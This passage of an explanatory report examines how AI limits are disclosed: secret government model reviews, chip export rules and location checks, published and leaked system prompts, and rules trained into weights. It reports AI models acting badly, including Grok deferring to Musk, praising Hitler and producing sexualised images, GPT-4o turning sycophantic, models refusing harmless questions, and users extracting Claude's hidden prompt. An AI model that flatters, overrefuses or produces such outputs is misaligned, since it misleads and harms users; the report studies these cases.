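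The argument that secrecy prevents gaming also applies to the government's tests, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. A hostile government could also learn from a published benchmark what kinds of attack American officials thought feasible. Even the names of trusted partners might be worth hiding, because a spy who wanted access to Mythos could use them to choose whose systems to break into.

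Stanger accepts much of this. She writes that nobody can responsibly give an "unverified stranger" a tool that would help them make a pathogen, and that Anthropic may well have been right to hold back its model in April. But she objects that one company made the choice alone, and that the government responded with a review as opaque as the decisions it was reviewing. She also reports that in 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 representative citizens how platforms should deal with fraudulent deepfake advertisements, and that support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points once they had weighed the tradeoffs. Advocates of disclosure should take this result seriously, because people who can debate a rule may well choose some secrecy.

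The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, the exact threshold and perhaps partners' names, but not to the programme's legal basis, the criteria for choosing partners, the steps of a review or the way to contest its outcome. Protect Democracy made nearly the same distinction when it left the classified benchmarks and thresholds out of its request. It did ask for the participants' names, the one point on which the security argument and the demand for disclosure conflict. An official could meet most of the request by publishing a document that the government has already shown to several companies.

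### The six questions

The public knows more about the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude than about any other limit below, mainly because Anthropic had the money and legal standing to sue. A startup not invited to a partner programme has no comparable way to make anyone explain why it was excluded.

| Question | Suspended API account | Choice of Mythos Preview partners | Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | Federal review framework |
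|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule written down anywhere? | Yes, in the terms and usage policy | Unclear, since the choice may rest on case-by-case judgement | Yes, in a formal determination | Yes |
| Has the provider or government published it? | Yes, but not what triggers a suspension | Only the programme's purpose | Its main terms came out through litigation | No |
| Does the affected person learn that a limit was applied? | Yes | Not directly, because uninvited companies get no decision | Yes, by email | Participating developers do, but excluded companies and customers may not |
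| Does that person get a reason? | Often only a general one | No | Yes, though Anthropic received the determination 16 days after its date | Unknown |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, to the same company | No public procedure | Yes, in court, with a rehearing request pending in November 2026 | No public procedure |
| Can an outsider test the rule? | Partly, by comparing accounts | No, without seeing how Anthropic compared candidates | Partly, since judges examined the record and disagreed about it | No |

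## What changes when limits on computing power are built into chips and clouds?

The US government restricted who could buy advanced AI chips for years before it restricted who could use Fable 5, a model that runs on such chips. Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but copying an advanced chip requires a factory worth billions of dollars. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, each with a serial number and a price in the tens of thousands of dollars, so a large order is hard to hide. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them.

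The data centres that hold these chips are concentrated too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions (groups of data centres open to paying customers). Thirty of those countries offered GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI.

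Chips become harder to count once they change hands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells to server builders and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert them, though it may not deliberately avoid finding out. Smuggling is common enough that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a single network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Governments and companies have therefore begun to add limits that apply after the first sale, both in the clouds that rent out chips and in the chips themselves.

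### Three places to put a limit

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy 1,000 Nvidia chips and rent most of them to a Chinese game developer. An export rule that anyone can read requires the seller to apply for a licence. The seller can still break the rule, and the government then has to find out and prosecute.

In a customer check, the cloud company asks the developer who owns it and what it wants the chips for, then accepts or refuses the rental. If the company refuses, it may tell the developer only that no capacity is available.

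A function in the chip or its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) applies whenever the chip is running. It might only report the chip's location, which is at the soft end of Brownsword's spectrum. A stricter design, at the hard end, would stop the chip from working without a valid licence. The game developer might never learn of either function.

### The export rule of November 2026

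For years, US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them in a data centre abroad. Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, targets such rentals. It took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence.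 The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, and data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). If these points are the export rules' usual measure, on which Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The Malaysian company in the example above could therefore work out that renting most of its 1,000 chips to the Chinese developer might need a licence. AI developers cannot make the same calculation for their models, because the threshold for models is classified.

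The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller files reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Anyone can read this rule and comment on it within 60 days, although it was already in force when the comment period opened. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A company that is refused a licence is told why, as far as national security allows, and can appeal within the department. But officials decide applications case by case and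 keep the records confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they treat similar companies alike.

The same document repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The department had announced in May 2025 that it would drop the scheme, and never enforced it. For about eighteen months, anyone who read only the regulations would have misunderstood what the government required. This was a mild failure of what Fuller called congruence, since the department had told the public about its decision.

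### What a cloud company checks

The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that in high-risk cases exporters should also collect the names of executives, the addresses of facilities and a statement of what the customer will use the chips for. This statement makes it possible to compare the intended use with the customer's ordinary business. Unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, for example, might justify further questions.

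A cloud company can also calculate how much computing each customer has done. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the fraction of that speed they reached and by the time they ran. If a customer runs 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% of that speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the total is

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

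That is about a tenth of the training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. The company can estimate the figure from billing records without looking at the customer's data. But the figure does not show whether the computing is for a video game or a cyber weapon, so a limit based on use has to rely on the customer's own account or on closer monitoring.

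Faisal relays a report in The Information that neoclouds, cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, this is an undisclosed rule that affects companies with no Nvidia contract. A neocloud that receives fewer chips than it requested might not learn whether Nvidia objected to one of its customers or preferred another buyer. The customer might not know that Nvidia had seen its name.

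### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Neither a licence nor a customer list shows where a chip is a year after the sale. Location verification is meant to fill this gap. The most practical version relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, and works as follows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because nobody knows the number.
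2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip and not from another one nearby.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance and compares it with the place where the chip is supposed to be.

If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be at most vt/2 from the server. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km if the message went by fibre all the way. The chip also needs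 time to sign, and if signing were known to take 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit in fibre would fall to 800 km.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 20-millisecond reply is consistent with any distance up to 3,000 km, so it would neither rule out the mainland nor show that the chip had moved. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because busy networks and indirect routes also delay signals. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only make the chip look further away than it is.

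With several landmark servers, the chip must lie where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a refinement that uses each server's past measurements to find the most likely place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) includes an estimate by the Georgetown research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. In fibre, a round-trip timing error of a third of a millisecond can shift the result by that much. The check can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

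The location also does not show who is using the chip or for what. A chip can be where its licence requires while a Chinese company rents it from abroad, the practice the November rule targets. The signature does not identify the model the chip is running either, which would require another form of attestation. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot reply, so the method gives little information until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network.

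### From an optional tool to a condition of supply

Nvidia announced its location software in December 2025 as an optional service that data centres could use to monitor the health and inventory of their chips, The Decoder reported. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the free software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help prevent smuggling (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines reply delays with telemetry (data that servers automatically report about themselves), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board (Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia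 export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It will go with two other bills, one that would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and one that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three is law yet.

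The committee's text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the department may choose the mechanism, which could rely on location checks, inspections, or certificates from the companies that hold the chips. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so companies might know when to expect an inspector.

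Lawmakers had trouble finding out whether chip tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia, which knew the most about the technology, let its trade association give Congress a more doubtful answer than it gave him.

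### China's suspicion

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it sold in China. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulators said that Nvidia had developed mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). They also mentioned American lawmakers' demand for tracking. Nvidia has strongly denied that its products contain backdoors (hidden means of access).

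The regulators published no proof that the H20 could be disabled remotely, but the idea had precedents. Before the Chip Security Act existed, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends chips that need periodic authorisation and lock themselves if tampered with. The bill that reached the defence package is about detecting diversion, and a chip can answer a location challenge without an off switch. Still, a buyer has reason to wonder whether a later update could add one.

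Testing cannot fully remove this doubt, because a dormant function is undetectable until something triggers it. Location checks also need a part of the chip that its owner cannot alter, or the owner could change the results. That protection lets officials in Washington believe the results, but it also means that buyers in Beijing or Jakarta get a sealed component that communicates with a foreign company's servers.

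### Are the checks worth having?

Supporters of chip tracking argue that the present system is failing. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the United States has "no idea" where its most important chips go. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Tracking would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, because the server needs only a signature and a delay, but they based this rating on their own judgement, not tests. An early version has worked on H100 chips.

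Supporters do not expect the checks to catch every smuggler. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. A check could be worth a few million dollars a year even if it only made smuggling slower and more expensive.

The privacy argument is convincing when the software measures only the delay, which reveals little beyond a rough location. It is weaker when the software also collects telemetry such as power use, which can show how hard a customer's chips are working and when. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists "unnecessarily-broad surveillance" among the unsolved problems of using secure hardware to check how people use computing power. A narrower design would collect only the signed reply and the delay, and delete both once the chip had passed the check.

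The industry association also warned that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips, as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports. The association has a commercial interest in selling chips with few conditions, and the location-technology companies that support the bill may hope to sell their services. But the H20 dispute showed that the loss of trust is a real harm.

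Gomes argues that if a country loses access to chips and gets no supervised alternative, its companies may turn to smugglers, unregulated providers or models they can run on ordinary hardware. Some activity would then move out of auditable data centres to places where nobody can audit it. Gomes still favours checks built into hardware, but combined with wider access to models. That access would give countries outside the United States and China a reason to accept the checks.

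Honest users worry most about errors. If network trouble caused one in a thousand of the 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's system to fail a check each day, there would be 100 false alarms a day. These would do little harm if each led only to another test and then a phone call. But if an alarm stopped the chips or the next delivery, a hospital that rents the chips could lose its service because of a faulty cable. Avellar and Grunewald intend their methods to detect possible violations, which would be investigated before any penalty, but a chip that automatically disabled itself would skip the investigation.

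### A public law with a private mechanism

If the Chip Security Act passes, its text will be public, but Commerce officials and engineers will later make most of the decisions that matter to a chip's owner. The officials will choose the mechanism. If they choose location checks, engineers will decide how slow a reply must be to count as a failure, how many failures trigger an alarm and how often the firmware changes. Citron found that programmers rewrote Colorado's benefits law in this way without meaning to. Congress would be leaving these decisions to others on purpose, because legislators could not sensibly set a delay in milliseconds.

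Some of these choices could still be public. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require "robust consultation with the public" before the final regulation and some flexibility for countries whose laws restrict the transfer of data. It would also let the department demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to give the required confirmation. The government would learn about errors from these reports, but an owner would also need to see the failed check and be able to contest it.

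The case for secrecy is weaker here than for a cyber-misuse filter. The distance limit depends on the speed of light and a secret key, so revealing how the check works would not make it less reliable. A manufacturer could publish the method, its error rates, the data it collects and the consequences of a failure, and keep only the keys and some fraud signals secret. It could also promise that the function will never disable a chip, and let independent experts examine each firmware update before release. These steps would not satisfy a government determined to distrust American hardware, but they would give other buyers evidence beyond Nvidia's assurances.

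The table compares the November export rule with the two controls that Nvidia applies to neoclouds.

| Question | November export rule | Nvidia's reported customer-list requirement | Nvidia's location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule written down anywhere? | Yes, in federal regulations | Probably, in Nvidia's internal procedures | Yes, at least in software |
| Has the government or company published it? | Yes | No | In outline |
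| Does the affected person learn that a limit was applied? | Yes, if they apply for a licence; a refused renter may not | The neocloud may notice a smaller allocation, but its customers may learn nothing | The neocloud may, if Nvidia tells it; its customers may not |
| Does that person get a reason? | Licence applicants do, as far as national security allows | Not necessarily | Unclear |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, within the Commerce Department | No public procedure | Unclear, and it may depend on Nvidia's contracts |
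| Can an outsider test the rule? | Partly, since the text is public but licensing records are not | Hardly, without comparing many neoclouds' orders | Partly, since a chip's owner can measure delays but not see how Nvidia judges them |

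## What do system prompts reveal about a provider's rules?

System prompts are usually in plain language, so anyone who obtains one can see what a provider or an application builder asked of the model. Hardly anyone who depends on an AI chip, by contrast, could read its firmware. System prompts can also be far more specific than usage policies. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, instructs Claude not to explain malicious code, even for educational purposes, and never to give the dose of a child's over-the-counter medicine from memory.

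### How a prompt reaches the model

When a user sends a chatbot a question, the provider's software puts the system prompt in front of it, fills in details such as the date, and sends the combined text to the model. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the model keeps no memory of it afterwards, so the software has to supply it again with each new message. The provider can therefore change a rule in the prompt without retraining the model, which takes time and a lot of computing power. An employee can edit the text in a minute, and the new wording can apply to the next conversation.

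The model receives all its instructions as one long text, with markers that show where each part came from. Providers train their models to rank the parts, usually with the provider's own rules first, the application builder's next and the user's last. If a tutoring company has told the model to stick to the syllabus, a student cannot lift that limit by asking. But the company cannot authorise the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the provider's rule outranks its own. A higher-ranking rule can also leave some choices to the user. For example, Anthropic lets users ask Claude to swear, but not to write malware.

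Models learn this ranking in training and can fail to follow it. Users can type text that claims to come from Anthropic, so the company warns Claude in the system prompt to treat such text with caution. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Prompts still have a measurable effect. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt than it did through the API with no system prompt.

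### Text that only some conversations contain

The software includes the standing prompt from the start and can add other text later if something triggers it. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic names six reminders and warnings that it may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder". Anthropic doesn't give the wording of any of them there, and it explains the purpose of only one, which it attaches to the user's message in long conversations to help Claude keep to its instructions.

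If a network administrator asks about a suspicious log file and a cyber classifier fires, the software could add a warning to the prompt without showing it to the administrator. This is prompt modification, which Anthropic also listed among the methods for Fable 5's hidden limit. In this case, Anthropic has disclosed that the insertions exist and promises never to use them to reduce Claude's restrictions. But two people who have read the same published prompt may still be subject to different rules, and neither can look up the difference.

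A rule in the standing system prompt can be just as hard for users to notice when it is applied. Anthropic tells Claude that if a conversation "feels risky or off", then "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer", but does not tell Claude to mention that it is holding back. Anyone can read this rule, but a user who gets a short answer because of it may think the answer is complete.

### Grok's prompt in 2025

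The best-known disputes about system prompts concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also replies to posts on X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

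xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change after users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

xAI did not yet keep a public archive of its prompts. Babuschkin defended the company by pointing out that Grok would show its instructions to users. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote in a post that later disappeared. Users had indeed found the rule because Grok revealed it, but they also had to think of asking the right question. And if his account is right, a single employee could change how Grok answered a political question without anyone else's approval.

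The next change was noticeable in Grok's ordinary replies. On 14 May, it began answering posts about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that lacks good evidence. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

The following evening xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, as Gizmodo reported. The change had "circumvented" the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not identify the person responsible, Neowin noted, and said only that the instruction required a specific response on a political topic. But it started publishing Grok's prompts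 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The archive soon proved useful when, over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Reporters found the new lines, and users accused Grok of tilting to the right again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness and paused Grok's replies.

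xAI later blamed obsolete instructions for Grok's behaviour, rather than the new lines that had seemed the obvious cause. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had put these instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. People who had studied that history to explain Grok's behaviour had therefore not seen the text that xAI blamed.

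The timing partly supports xAI's account, because the Hitler posts came within a day of the update but several days after the public lines. Both sets of instructions may have contributed. Musk also wrote at first that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. If so, the instructions brought out something that Grok had learned in training.

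xAI disclosed another problem on 15 July. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion, it would search for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. By xAI's account, as Willison (2025) relays it, the model did this because it knew which company had made it. The company added a line to the published prompt requiring "independent analysis". Before that, someone reading the prompt for an instruction to agree with Musk could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that Grok didn't defer to him.

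### From embarrassment to evidence

In November 2025, Grok generated posts saying that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

A more serious case began in January 2026, when users of X had Grok make sexualised images of women and children. After the British MP Jess Asato objected, users made such images of her too, and she sued xAI in the High Court in London. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that the system prompt is central to her claim. Her lawyers allege that xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content".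 GDN Online notes that the prompts they cite also told Grok not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes. The court may therefore have to consider how the instructions worked together.

In an American class action, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) alleges that xAI used the system prompt to instruct its model to assume good intent even when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl". These are allegations, and xAI had not filed a defence to Asato's claim by July 2026. But a written instruction is direct evidence of what a company asked its model to do, and such evidence would be harder to obtain if the company had trained the model to behave the same way.

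### What providers publish, and what they leave out

Publishing system prompts is mostly voluntary, although American government buyers can ask for some disclosure. Anthropic has published the prompts for its consumer apps since August 2024 and keeps earlier versions available, so readers can see when a rule changed. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that Fable 5.1's prompt had a long new section against reproducing lyrics. Anthropic had added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

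Another edit bears on the frontier development limit that Anthropic first hid in Fable 5. On 30 October 2026, the Opus 5 prompt described Fable 5.1 as having extra safety measures, compared with Mythos 5.1, for "biology, cybersecurity, and LLM R&D". On 9 November, the equivalent sentence about Fable 5.2 mentioned only biology and cybersecurity. The edit doesn't show whether Anthropic dropped the LLM R&D measure, applied it to Mythos as well or merely shortened the sentence.

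Much of what Claude receives is missing from this archive. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work. Anthropic doesn't apply the consumer prompt to the API, where application builders can write their own. The student using the tutoring company's app would learn nothing about that company's instructions from Anthropic's page.

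Published prompts can also omit tool instructions, which tell a model what its tools do and when to use them. These instructions can affect which sources the model consults or whether it ends a conversation. Fable 5's published prompt told Claude to give an abusive user one warning before ending the chat. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention ending chats, but when Willison asked Claude about it, Claude described a detailed procedure and attributed it to a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it publishes only part of Claude's instructions.

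xAI's repository contains templates for Grok's main chat assistant and for features such as search summaries, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. In July 2025 the company was still updating the repository by hand, which Willison considered inadequate. He suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

When the Future of Life Institute compared providers in July 2025, OpenAI and Google published no system prompts for their leading chatbots. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. This claim overlooks xAI, but it suggests that OpenAI and Google still weren't publishing theirs. OpenAI has released at least one prompt with the open-source code of its programming tool, Codex CLI. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that this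 prompt includes a ban on talking about goblins.

Users have also recovered many unpublished prompts and shared them in public collections. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) draws on one of these. Recovered text can fill gaps in the official archives, but a model may paraphrase its instructions or make some up. Even experts can struggle to interpret the result. In July 2025 Willison relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt. He then added that the refusal might be a display error, and that a prompt another user had apparently obtained might have come from a web search.

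### Why a published prompt is weak evidence on its own

Outsiders cannot confirm that the published system prompt is the one in use. The provider may have forgotten to update the page, or it may be testing another version on some users. A software update may also bring back old instructions, as xAI reported in July 2025. These mismatches can occur without dishonesty, but a dishonest provider could also deliberately publish one prompt and use another. Readers would need proof that the running system uses the published text.

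The same words also have different effects on different models. Anthropic cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because its Fable 5 models worked better with a smaller one, according to The Decoder. The company had found that examples helped earlier models but tended to constrain the new ones. An auditor who tests a published prompt on an older model could therefore get results that don't apply to the current one.

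For the same reason, a deleted instruction does not prove that the provider has dropped the rule. Anthropic used to tell Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It removed this instruction for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The instruction was back in Fable 5.1's prompt. If Willison was right, Anthropic wanted the same behaviour throughout but needed the instruction only for some models.

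Published prompts are most useful to people who test them. A researcher can send the same questions to a model through the API, with and without the published prompt, to measure the prompt's effect, and then compare both sets of answers with the provider's app. If the app's answers differ consistently from those given with the published prompt, something else is affecting them, such as a tool instruction, text inserted only under certain conditions, or a filter. The test would not identify which, but without the published text the researcher could not separate the effect of the known instructions from the rest.

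### The six questions

System prompts do well on the first question, because a prompt is by definition written down. The other answers vary widely.

| Question | Standing prompt in Claude's apps | Anthropic's conditional reminders | Grok's instruction of February 2025 | A tutoring company's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule written down anywhere? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the provider or builder published it? | One version of the core text | The names, but not the wording | No, though Grok would show it to users | Usually not |
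| Does the affected person learn that a limit was applied? | Only if Claude mentions it | Only if Claude mentions it | Only by checking Grok's displayed reasoning | They may see a refusal, but not the instruction |
| Does that person get a reason? | Sometimes | Not necessarily | No | Only if the company allows it |
| Is there an appeal? | No, only a feedback button | No, only a feedback button | No formal one, though public complaints led xAI to reverse it | Only if the company offers one |
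| Can an outsider test the rule? | Yes, by comparing answers with and without the prompt | With difficulty, since the triggers and wording are unpublished | Yes, while it was in use | Partly, by comparing the app with the same model through the API |

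## What happens to a rule when it is trained into a model's weights?

A developer can train a model to follow a rule instead of repeating the rule in every system prompt. The rule then affects answers through the weights, so users cannot recover it by asking to see the prompt. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's description or infer the rule from the model's behaviour.

### From a sentence to a change in the numbers

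Suppose a developer wants a model to follow the principle "do not give dangerous advice". Training software works with examples and scores, so the developer first has to convert the principle into that form.

Training can begin with example answers. A staff member or another model writes questions and gives each an answer that follows the rule. The software then has the model predict each answer piece by piece and adjusts the weights to make the example's wording more likely.

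The developer can then collect ratings. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person or another model picks the better one. Anthropic used to rely on simple principles for this, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist, according to Fortune (2026). From many such choices, the developer can train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. In a common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

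P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores two points more than B, the chance is about 88%.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers new questions and the reward model scores the answers. The software then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One weight might go from 0.4127 to 0.4129, and billions of others also change slightly.

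Anthropic uses Claude for some of this work. The company's main guide to how Claude should behave is a long public document it calls a constitution. Anthropic says Claude generates conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models.

### How a model learns to refuse harmless questions

Each of these steps can change the rule, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 100 of the training questions contain the word "poison". In 95 of them the user wants to hurt somebody, and the other five are harmless, such as a cat owner asking which houseplants are poisonous. The raters judge all 100 correctly. But a reward model that favours refusal whenever the word "poison" appears will match their judgments 95% of the time, and five counterexamples may be too few for training to correct this. The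 finished model then refuses the cat owner. Among real users, harmless questions about poison probably far outnumber malicious ones, so most of these refusals would be errors.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists judging a request harmful because of "superficial features" among the faults of an overcautious model. It also warns that a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the user, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it was talking to, and that trait could show up in conversations about other subjects.

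The weighting of different scores matters too. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, even though the rule against flattery in the company's written specification had not changed. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals.

### Why an auditor cannot read the rule

An auditor who opened a file of weights would see billions of unlabeled numbers. The numbers that make the model more likely to refuse a request for dangerous advice also help it with grammar, chemistry and everything else, and each contributes only a little. The example answers and ratings used in training would be easier to read, but developers usually keep them private.

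However, a model can memorise text that it has seen often in training, and a user can sometimes get it to repeat that text. Part of Anthropic's internal guidance became public this way in late 2025.

### The "soul document"

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss was extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day Anthropic released the model when he noticed that it sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent sections of their prompts, but this one was unusually specific. Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis. He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

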